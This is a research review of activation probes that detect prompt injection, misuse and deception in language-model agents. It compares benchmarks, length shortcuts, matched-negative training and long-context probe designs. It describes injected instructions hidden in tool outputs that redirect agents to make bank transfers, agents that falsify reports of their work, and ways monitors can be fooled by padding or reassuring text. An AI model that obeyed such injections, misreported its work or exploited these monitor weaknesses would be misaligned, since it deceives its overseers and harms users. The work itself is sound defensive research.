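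Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a simpler probe that uses one activation, at the last token of the user's message, without TaskTracker's before-and-after comparison. For a harder test, Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, then repeatedly trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 66.7% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless inputs. Llama Guard caught 27.4% of the injections and flagged 3.0% of harmless inputs.

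A probe can produce many more false positives on ordinary text from an unfamiliar source. One probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of held-out emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but the gap is far too large for sampling to explain. A company that connects an existing probe to its mail archive could see a similar jump in false positives even if its prompts stay the same length.

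The TaskTracker study's test injections and the HotPotQA documents came from sources that were not in the training data, so Fomin goes too far in criticising the study for training and testing within the same datasets. But the researchers made both the training and test examples by inserting a task into a question-answering passage, and a probe may learn regularities that come from this procedure.

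### Long retrieval prompts

Kasundra and colleagues ran one of the few tests that combine retrieval with long inputs. They wrote 282 test cases of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including retrieval workflows, long conversations and incident reports, and inserted unsafe content or attacks at various depths in about half of them. AprielGuard, which has eight billion parameters, caught 96% of the unsafe content with a false positive rate of 1%, and 98% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 11%. It did about as well on these cases as on short public benchmarks, or better.

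AprielGuard's training data included sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, which may be why it avoided the large losses reported in *LongGuard*. But the same team built the model and the test, and they tried no other guard model on the long cases and no short versions of those cases. There were only 282 long cases, with no separate figures for retrieval or for each length range, so a weakness in retrieval or at a particular length could easily go unnoticed. Having the model write out its reasoning first lowered its recall of unsafe content in these inputs from 96% to 78%.

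The team's separate benchmark of agent workflows, also up to 32,000 tokens, did include other models, among them Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier. It accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each input into overlapping pieces and kept the highest score. The classifier's FPR for attacks was 17% on the short public benchmarks and 71% on the agent workflows. Taking the maximum over more pieces could explain much of the increase, but so could the tool calls and execution traces in the workflows.

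### Deception and misuse probes

No one appears to have published a test of a deception or misuse probe inside a retrieval pipeline. For misuse, the closest test is Kramár and colleagues' work with long Gemini prompts. Those prompts contained code rather than prose by several authors, and no search system had selected the code.

For deception, the nearest evidence comes from agents that use tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes for falsification, in which an agent misreports what it did or found. The researchers fed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. A retrieval system that handles many harmless queries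 would probably need a limit at least that strict. Because the activations come from GLM reading Gemini's transcripts, the probe can detect only signs of deception in the text, not those present only in Gemini's own activations.

*Telling FIBS* reports tests of deception probes on long transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which agents may try to sabotage their work. The paper's conversations about novels resemble retrieval more closely, but each contains only one passage, so the probe is never tested on several documents that contradict one another or contain their own instructions.

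## Do probes for injected instructions detect the instruction or the length of the text?

Probes for injected instructions detect both the instruction and the length of the text, and the usual test cannot separate the two. Hiding an instruction in an email or a file makes the email or file longer. In benchmarks, the instruction also tends to appear at the same few points in an agent's task. A probe can therefore score well by tracking how much text the agent has just read and how far into the task it is. Real files vary much more in length, so a probe that relies on these cues will make mistakes in real use.

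### Seven numbers that nearly match a probe

Kale and Vishwanath measured how well a detector can perform using only these cues. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. A run combines a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as sending money to a particular account, which is hidden in data that the agent will read. The researchers collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models.

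The standard test takes every point in an attacked run where the agent is about to act and labels it positive if the latest tool output contains injected text and negative otherwise. The negatives include the start of the run, before the agent has opened anything, so they differ from the positives in timing and text length as well as injected text.

To measure how much this helps a detector, the researchers trained a logistic regression that had no access to the model and used only seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

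This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in the applications it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. Probes trained with the standard recipe scored 0.97 to 1.00, and the four position numbers alone scored 0.80 to 0.86.

The baseline's AUROC fell sharply, to between 0.65 and 0.75, when the researchers compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment without the injection. Position no longer helped, but length still helped a little because the twin lacked the injected text. When the researchers gave the twin harmless text of a similar length in place of the injection, the AUROC fell further, to between 0.59 and 0.65.

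Even where its AUROC is high, the baseline would make a poor monitor. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. On new tasks in the same applications, it flagged 6% to 15% of normal outputs, depending on the model. It caught a median of about 55% of *successful attacks*, those in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, and about 34% in new applications. The standard probes caught 79% and 80%, respectively, so they must be using something besides these seven numbers.

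Suppose that harmless tool outputs in the training data have about 300 tokens and an injection adds 150. A detector that relies on length, flagging everything above 400 tokens, would score very well on similar data. But it would flag every contract in a folder of 2,000-token contracts and miss a one-line injection in a 200-token email.

### One bill, five versions

In one of the AgentDojo tasks, a user asks the agent to pay a bill for December 2023. The attacker has put a block of text in the file, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, which tells the agent to make a different bank transfer first. Kale and Vishwanath compared this attack with four other versions of the same moment:

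- The clean twin is the ordinary bill, with a car rental charge and a total.
- The *look-alike* has the same block and signature, but the message only says that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The plain-text attack has the attacker's request without the block around it.
- The harmless instruction is a sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe flags the original attack and the plain-text attack but not the other three. The comparison with the clean twin resembles TaskTracker's, which also holds the conversation fixed. To check that the twins were close matches, the researchers replayed clean runs with the injection inserted. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

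At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes did even worse on the look-alikes than on the twins, flagging a median of 98% of them in the applications from their training data. Attack formatting was enough to trigger the probes, even when the message inside was about a meeting.

The standard test also did not show large differences between models. The probes on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B both scored 0.99 on it, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the gpt-oss probe caught 90% of attacks and the Qwen probe caught 7%.

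### Matched negatives in the training data

To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added these harmless cases to the training data. For each attack in the signed-block format, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives, and the plain-text version as a positive. They also added every other point from the clean runs. For the tests in applications seen during training, each model's training data already had at least 12,000 negatives, and they added no more than 584 look-alikes. They did not train any probe on the harmless instructions.

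The table gives the median share of each case that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

| Case | Standard, seen applications | Repaired, seen applications | Standard, new applications | Repaired, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
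| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The repaired probes also use a different classifier, so the researchers held the classifier fixed and tested each kind of added negative separately. Adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean points from other positions cut them only to 45%, so the benefit came mostly from matching the moment of the attack. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Each kind of negative mainly reduced the probes' reliance on the cue it was designed to control, which is good evidence that the original probes used both cues.

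The repair only partly carried over to other formats. The researchers put harmless notices after a "TODO:" prefix or a fake system-message header, which appeared only in attacks in the training data. In applications seen during training, the repaired probe still flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 92% for the same classifier without the additions.

The results in new applications are also mixed. The repaired probe caught far fewer plain-text attacks there at the default threshold. Much of that loss comes from the threshold, because the repaired probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78). But when the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the repaired one 74%. They explain that such a strict threshold is above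 most clean twins' scores, so most of the shortcut's effect doesn't show up.

False alarms matter to an operator because each one triggers a slower second check. If 1% of tool outputs in seen applications contained attacks, the standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, and the repaired probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, the standard probe's checks would take about 88 hours and the repaired probe's about 21.

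The researchers also trained a text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With the matched negatives, it separated attacks from twins about as well as the repaired probe in applications it had seen in training, and it flagged only 4% of look-alikes. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's bank account and email address within an application, which may make the task easier for both detectors. In new applications, with a threshold set on the training applications, the filter caught 38% of successful attacks and the repaired probe caught 82%. In this comparison, the main advantage of using activations was that the threshold still worked in a new application.

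### A strong result on eight models

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that activations show when a model has just read an injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues developed the training recipe that Kale and Vishwanath used for their standard probes. They tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with combinations of AgentDojo's four applications, six attack templates and four system prompts.

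The researchers trained each probe on eight combinations of application, template and system prompt, and tested it on 16 others in which all three were new. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, and it was 0.977 on Kimi-K3, the largest model. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer that did best on the test data.

Several controls support the result. Random directions in the activations had average AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the high scores. The probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks, and 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo after training only on English text. When another language model rewrote injections until they fooled the agent, the probes on the two models tested reached 0.999 and 0.992. The rewriting model did not optimise its text against the probes, however.

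Dong and colleagues also looked for shortcuts by comparing the probe's AUROC on its training data with its AUROC on the new combinations. The gap shrank as they added training data, which they take as a sign that the probe was relying less on shortcuts. This is true of cues specific to the training combinations, such as the wording of one template. But an injection lengthens the tool output in all four applications, so a probe that used only length and position would also have a small gap.

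This is a practical problem, because the seven-number baseline reached 0.91 to 0.96 in applications absent from its training data. The baseline's score cannot be subtracted from the probes' scores because the two studies split their data differently, but the ranges overlap. The Chinese version keeps the structure of the original, so the shortcut is probably still present.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by length. At the start of the model's reasoning, the researchers inserted a two-option question about what it had just read, and measured the probability the model gave to each option. On Qwen3-8B, asking whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond predicted injections with an AUROC of 0.947, without a probe. On six of the other models, the best question scored at least 0.837. This suggests that the models represent something about the instruction's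 content. But the researchers picked the best of 96 relevant questions for each model, and did not test the questions on harmless look-alikes, which also contain text addressed to the agent.

### A banner of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already found a similar problem in an agent that uses websites and runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes screenshots as well as text. The researchers replayed 80 recorded web tasks and added a malicious instruction to one step of each. They put it in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text or in a message returned by a tool. On the 20 test tasks, the probes' AUROCs were 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool messages.

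The first control was a classifier given four numbers: the step, the total number of steps, the prompt length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. It scored 1.000 for both kinds of text injection because the difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A monitor in use would have no clean version to compare with. The control shows that the test can be passed using length alone, but not that the probes used length. The probes' lower scores suggest that they did not use it fully.

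We can learn more about the probes themselves from a rougher control, in which the researchers added harmless text of about the same length in the same places, such as a footer or a note about a rate limit. The AUROCs for ranking the attack above the harmless text were 0.355 and 0.362. The probes scored the harmless text higher than the attack in 70% of the tasks for page text and 85% for tool messages.

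The four numbers scored only 0.614 for banners, because a banner in a screenshot adds almost no tokens. The researchers instead replaced the banner's content and kept its position, size, font and colour, without retraining the probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
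| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe distinguished gibberish from a clean page as well as it distinguished a real attack from one, and it could not tell the gibberish from the attack. Its score of 0.998 therefore came mostly from detecting the presence of text in a banner. The probe may be somewhat sensitive to meaning, since it scored 0.718 against harmless instructions, but the researchers had only five of these. The gibberish also kept the attacks' capital letters and punctuation, so the probe may have responded to their typographical style.

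Li and colleagues also trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels. It then scored 0.492 on the real test labels, so its original high score was not an artefact of memorising noise. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because steps within a task are not independent. With 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for the gibberish comparison was 0.327 to 0.647, which includes a moderate ability to tell the two apart. They added the banner and length controls after seeing the 0.998 score, and they present these controls as exploratory. They conclude that their evidence supports the claim that the probe separates clean pages from this kind of attack, but not that it detects malicious content.

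### Signals that remain when length is equal

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, designed their prompts so that length and format could not reveal whether a command was an order or material to process. For example, the same command is an order in "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and material in "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". Each command appeared in both roles, with and without quotation marks. With 60 commands and six families of wording, this made 1,440 prompts per model.

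The strictest test reversed the training data's link between role and quotation marks, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probes scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using seven surface features, including length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508. This is the clearest evidence that probes can use activations to distinguish an instruction from data without relying on length.

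However, the surface classifier did not use the words in the prompts, which state the role plainly, so the probes may partly detect phrases like "Execute this request". They still scored 0.951 and 0.943 on wording families left out of training, so they did not depend on particular phrases, but a real attacker can use any of those phrases too. Yu and colleagues also applied the average difference between the two roles, without retraining, to 192 AgentDojo runs. It separated runs in which the attack succeeded from runs in which the agent resisted, with an AUROC of up to 0.835, which the mere presence of an injection cannot explain.

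Length can also be a shortcut for deception detectors, because an instruction to lie makes the prompt longer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this with a score that needs no training. The score starts from a matrix with one row for each token's activation. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The score, called the residual rank, is

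1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

averaged over the layers. It is high when the activations spread over many directions. More tokens also tend to raise it, so a long honest prompt could look deceptive.

Nyoma asked a small Qwen model about 20 geography facts. The model answered honestly when asked directly and falsely in a role-play. The score averaged 0.160 for honest answers and 0.238 for lies. Nyoma then padded the honest prompts to the length of the role-play prompts by repeating the word "Note:", which raised their average to 0.179. Every lie still scored above the honest answer to the same question, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000. Padding closed about a quarter of the gap, so length explained some of the difference but not most of it.

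The control is weaker than the perfect score suggests. Repeating one word adds little variety to the activations, and ordinary prose of the same length might raise the probe's score more. The lies also came with role-play instructions that the honest prompts lacked.

*Rift* also includes a length-matched test of trained probes. A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in four other languages when both kinds of prompt were about 73 tokens long. Transfer between models was less reliable. When Nyoma trained a probe on Qwen and tested it on Microsoft's Phi-3, padding reduced the AUROC from 0.96 to nearly zero, an almost complete reversal of the ranking. The filler seems to affect Phi-3 unusually strongly, so padding can cause probe failures as well as reveal them.

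### How much of the accuracy is real detection?

The most useful comparison is between the shares of attacks and look-alikes that a probe flags at the same threshold. The look-alikes have the same position and formatting as the attacks and a similar length, so a probe that relied only on those cues would flag both equally often. The table shows Kale and Vishwanath's medians, with thresholds set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications.

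| Probe | Applications | Successful attacks flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Seen | 79% | 22% |
| Standard | New | 80% | 52% |
| Repaired | Seen | 95% | 2% |
| Repaired | New | 82% | 12% |

Standard probes detect something about the injected request, since they flag attacks more often than look-alikes in both settings. But in new applications the gap between the two rates is only 28 percentage points, even though the same kind of probe scores an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the standard test. Most of the probes' apparent ability to generalise to new applications comes from cues that harmless text can share. The repair widens the gap to 70 points, so the activations contain much more usable information about the request than probes learn to use from the standard training data.

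These figures are for attacks that fooled the agent, which are easier to detect. In new applications, the standard probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for successful attacks and from 0.74 to 0.95 for attacks the agent ignored. Missing an ignored attack does less harm, so a probe can be more useful in practice than its average over all attacks suggests.

The figures also come from fairly short inputs. Both AgentDojo studies limited the context to 32,000 tokens, and the average length was between about 2,800 and 5,600 tokens in the six models for which Dong and colleagues report it. Training with clean twins makes a probe insensitive to position and length only within the range covered in training. If an agent opened a 100,000-token file, the input would be well outside that range, even for a repaired probe.

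## Which probe designs and training data carry over to long inputs?

A probe trained only on short prompts can work on prompts of nearly a million tokens if it averages scores over small groups of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues chose a design of this kind for Gemini, and it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. An ordinary attention probe had similar error rates after training on long prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. Both approaches reduce dilution and limit false alarms, but they don't correct for a change in what the activations mean.

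### Seven rules on the same twelve tokens

A plain mean lets irrelevant text drown out a request, and a plain maximum lets one odd token flag a whole codebase. The improved designs try to avoid both problems. Here are invented token scores for two short texts:

- Attack: 0, 0, −1, 0, 4, 1, 4, 5, 0, −1, 0, 0
- Harmless text: 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, −4, 0, 0, 0

The attack has several high scores close together. The harmless text has one very high score, perhaps at the name of a hacking tool, and one very low score, perhaps at a phrase about repairing the flaw. The plain maximum is 5 for the attack and 6 for the harmless text, so it wrongly ranks the harmless text above the attack.

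The running-average probe from the Gemini tests keeps the highest value of the average Eₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·Eₜ₋₁, where s is a token's score. In the attack, E is 1.88, 1.44, 2.72 and 3.86 after tokens five to eight, then falls. The lone 6 in the harmless text raises E to only 2.94. The smoothing covers very few tokens, because the latest two have three-quarters of the weight.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced a version of this rule that first converts each token score to a number between 0 and 1, so a single token can raise the average from 0 to at most 0.5. The formula in the Gemini study averages the raw scores, which have no upper limit, so one extreme token can have a much larger effect. This may explain some of the false alarms the rule produced on long Gemini prompts.

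The maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues used in their high-stakes probes, averages every stretch of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

score = maxₜ (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w.

With a window of four tokens, the attack scores 14/4 = 3.5 and the harmless text scores 6/4 = 1.5. A longer window suppresses lone tokens more strongly, but a window longer than the suspicious passage dilutes the request.

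Kramár and colleagues' preferred design, the rolling attention probe, replaces the plain mean in each window with an attention-weighted one. For a window of ten tokens ending at token t, the score is

(aₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + aₜvₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ),

where v is a token's value and a is its positive weight, both computed by learned formulas. The probe keeps the highest window score. Because the weights compete only with nine neighbours, a million tokens elsewhere in the prompt cannot reduce a request's share.

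Suppose the probe in the four-token window example gives weight 3 to the attack tokens that score 4, 4 and 5, and weight 1 to every other token. The best window in the attack then scores (12 + 1 + 12 + 15) / 10 = 4.0, and the harmless text still scores 1.5. If the hacking tool's name also had weight 3, the harmless text would score 3.0, so the benefit of weighting depends on how well the probe has learned its weights.

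*MultiMax* is Kramár and colleagues' name for the sum of maxima, with one maximum from each *head*, or learned scoring formula:

score = maxₜ v¹ₜ + maxₜ v²ₜ + … + maxₜ vᴴₜ.

If the first head produces the scores above, and a second head that looks for commands has a highest score of 3 in the attack and 0 in the harmless text, the totals are 8 for the attack and 6 for the harmless text. Combining different kinds of evidence has corrected the ranking. In a long input, though, the highest scores can come from unrelated places. The scores for a suspicious function name and a command in a comment 500,000 tokens later would be added as if the two were side by side.

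The last design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The probe computes a set of features for each token, multiplies each feature by a positive learned gate, and keeps the highest and lowest value of each feature across the text. A final layer weights each of these values. If the probe simply added the maximum and minimum of the scores in the example, the attack would score 5 − 1 = 4 and the harmless text 6 − 4 = 2. Including the minimum lets reassuring text lower the score, so an attacker might be able to lower it by adding such text, which would not work against a plain maximum.

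| Rule | Attack | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 3.86 | 2.94 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Attention within windows | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| MultiMax with two heads | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum and minimum | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Adding 900,000 tokens that score zero would reduce the attack's mean score to about 0.00001 and leave every other score in the table unchanged. Real filler doesn't always score zero, so under every rule that uses a maximum, long harmless prompts still have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Averaging within windows reduces the probability of a false alarm at each of those chances.

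### Attention with constant memory

An ordinary attention probe seems to need the whole text before it can compute its weights, which would make it awkward to use while a model is still reading or writing. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only two numbers: the current average A and the total weight so far, Z. When a token arrives with attention logit s and value v, the software computes

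Z′ = Z + eˢ, β = eˢ / Z′, A′ = A + β(v − A).

Z′ and A′ then replace Z and A, and the software can discard the token's activation.

In the attack example, the first four tokens each have weight 1, so Z = 4 and A = −0.25. The fifth token has value 4 and weight 3. Z rises to 7, β is 3/7, and A becomes −0.25 + (3/7) × 4.25 = 1.57. After all twelve tokens, A is 38/18 = 2.11, the same as the weighted mean computed all at once. In practice, the software stores the logarithm of Z because Z could become too large to represent.

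The method works because the formula for the attention logits is fixed and each token's logit depends only on that token's activation. Computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does for a linear probe. The rolling attention probe must also store the weights and values of the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far.

The update saves memory but does not reduce dilution. After 900,000 tokens of weight 1, a new token of weight 3 has a β of about 0.000003, so it barely changes the average.

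### Results on long Gemini prompts

The table compares the improved designs in the Gemini study. The researchers trained all but the last on short prompts only. "MultiMax scoring" means that they trained the probe with a different rule and switched to the sum of maxima for testing.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
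|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Rolling attention, 10 heads, MultiMax scoring | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 0.5% |
| Searched design (maximum and minimum) | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 0.1% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, MultiMax scoring | 0.0% | 6.53% | 8.35% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax training and scoring, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Ordinary attention, trained partly on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |

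The rolling attention probe is a large improvement on the older designs. If an operator received 10,000 long prompts and 10 were attacks, it would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 120 harmless prompts, while the running-average probe would flag about 1,350. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs, missed 6.06% of long attacks, twice the rolling attention probe's rate, but flagged slightly fewer long harmless prompts (0.7%).

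The first three designs perform too similarly to rank. The miss rates for the short-trained probes all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231, which suggests that the test set contained 231 attacks. If so, the three probes missed 7, 4 and 11 of them. Out of 812 long harmless prompts, they flagged 10, 15 and 14. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the rolling attention probe had a lower overall error than the searched design 51% of the time, and a lower overall error than the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time.

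The designs differ more in how much their false-alarm rates depend on length. The rolling attention probe's rate was less than twice as high on long prompts as on short ones. The searched design's rate increased more than tenfold, so an operator who set its threshold on short traffic would badly underestimate the number of alarms on long traffic.

The searched design is also more sensitive to the threshold. At the higher thresholds in the study's appendix, its miss rate on long attacks rose to 30.30%. The rolling attention probe's rose to 9.96%, or 4.76% with MultiMax scoring. Some of the difference may come from the researchers selecting different training runs, but such a large increase suggests that many long attacks score just above the searched design's usual threshold.

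The 20-head MultiMax probe detected every long attack but also flagged more than four in five harmless long prompts, which makes it useless. With the higher threshold, it still flagged 23.40% of them.

Both the hard maximum and the way a probe learns its token scores affect how often it flags long harmless prompts. The 20-head rolling attention probe flagged 6.53% of them with the same MultiMax scoring. Training with averages over windows may make the probe less likely to give extreme scores to isolated tokens. The number of heads also matters, since a MultiMax probe with fewer heads flagged 7.76%.

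### Long prompts and the automated search

AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary attention probe and produced about 2,500 designs. Each was trained on short prompts, but the score that guided the search included errors on long attacks, so the resulting design is not a clean test of transfer from short prompts to long ones. The paper's main text says the researchers left false alarms on long harmless prompts out of the score, but an appendix gives them a weight.

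Kramár and colleagues argue that this did not greatly distort the result, because the design also did well with a different model on 12 public datasets. But those datasets involve no length shift, so they cannot show how well the search would have handled long inputs if it had used only short prompts. The rolling attention probe is better evidence because it did not come from the search. However, the researchers chose it as their preferred design after seeing the test results, so its error on new data could be somewhat higher.

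The researchers believe that much of the search's early improvement came from selecting training runs that did better by chance. AlphaEvolve did find a version of MultiMax by itself early on, with a learned weight for each head in place of a plain sum. That version missed 7.79% of long attacks and flagged 1.11% of long harmless prompts.

### Design matters more than the random seed

Choosing the random seed (the set of starting weights) with the lowest validation error instead of the median seed reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 points for the typical design. Changing the design had a much larger effect. For median runs, Kramár and colleagues report test errors of 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for the mean probe. These figures are weighted averages over all the test sets, including jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so they don't measure the effect on long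 inputs alone.

Designs with a hard maximum are an exception. For the 20-head rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring, test error was 7.6% in the median run, 4.5% in the run the researchers selected and 2.2% in the best run on the test data. Choosing a run well could therefore matter almost as much as choosing a design. The validation set had no long prompts, so the researchers could not use it to identify runs that would raise false alarms on them. Adding some long harmless prompts to the validation set would help, and would take much less compute than training on long prompts because the probe would only have to score them.

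### What training on long prompts costs

Training partly on long prompts cut the ordinary attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, probably because sharper attention weights reduce dilution. The comparison with the other designs is approximate, because the 1.34% and 1.17% in the table don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231 and 812. The researchers may have used a different selection of long prompts for this probe or averaged several runs.

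Training probes on long prompts is expensive mainly because so much data has to be moved. If each activation has 4,096 numbers stored at two bytes each, which is typical of a small open model, the activations at a single layer take up about 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt, compared with 8 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues could keep all their short training data in their processors' memory. With long prompts, they had to keep moving activations in and out, use smaller batches, and alternate between datasets so that the mixture stayed constant during training. Their custom software used the processors about five times more efficiently, but they still report a 22-fold increase in training cost.

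Whether training on long data is worth the extra compute depends on how many probes a developer trains. Running 100 seeds on long data takes as much compute as 2,200 short runs, and a search over thousands of designs would take far more. A developer who has already chosen a design and needs only a few runs could probably manage it. But they would have to train on long data again whenever a new version of the monitored model changes the activations enough to require a new probe.

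The probe trained on long inputs missed more multi-turn attacks than the rolling attention probe (29.34% against 26.25%), but it raised fewer false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security (4.92% against 11.48%). Training on million-token codebases trains a probe to find a request among irrelevant text, but not to recognise a malicious purpose that emerges over several messages.

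### Training a probe to judge a reply as it appears

Anthropic's researchers have built the smoothing into training, but their 2025 probe was trained on plain means and applied the moving average only in use. Cunningham and colleagues trained that probe on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They compared it with separate classifiers of different sizes by measuring how many harmful prompts each caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The moving-average probe performed between classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The plain mean probe had the same weights but did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. The researchers attribute the mean's weakness to long inputs, but did not report results by length.

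Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed a probe that monitors both the user's messages and the model's reply, and can stop the reply partway through. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single token with a strange activation has little effect. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token mean with a moving average, which needs only one stored number. A flag at any point blocks the rest of the reply, so the outcome effectively depends on the maximum of the moving average.

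Training a probe of this kind is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry questions before one turns to making a weapon. If every token counted equally, the probe would be trained to score the shared opening as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. It would end up scoring the opening at 50%, which could block many harmless conversations.

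To prevent this, the researchers give each position t a weight that depends on its smoothed score zₜ:

weightₜ = e^zₜ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …).

The training loss is the sum of the errors at each position, each multiplied by its weight. If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4, −3, 2 and 3, the last two positions have 99.7% of the weight, so there is almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any high score and penalises it heavily. This matches how the probe is used, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless reply.

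The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The 16-token smoothing and the weighted training each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Versions that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

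This is good evidence that smoothing and streaming work together, but not that they work on very long inputs. The researchers cut every test exchange at 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of the long Gemini prompts. Smoothing should reduce false alarms from isolated tokens at any length, but a long harmless codebase could still contain a 16-token stretch that looks dangerous throughout.

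### Mean or maximum on longer answers

The advantage of taking the maximum over tokens depends on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few of them. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compared aggregation rules for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They had three models write long factual answers of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens, and trained separate detectors for each limit. Both detectors in the table first convert each activation into 256 learned features. One then averages each feature over the answer, and the other keeps each feature's maximum.

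| Model | Mean, 256 tokens | Maximum, 256 tokens | Mean, 1,024 tokens | Maximum, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.669 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

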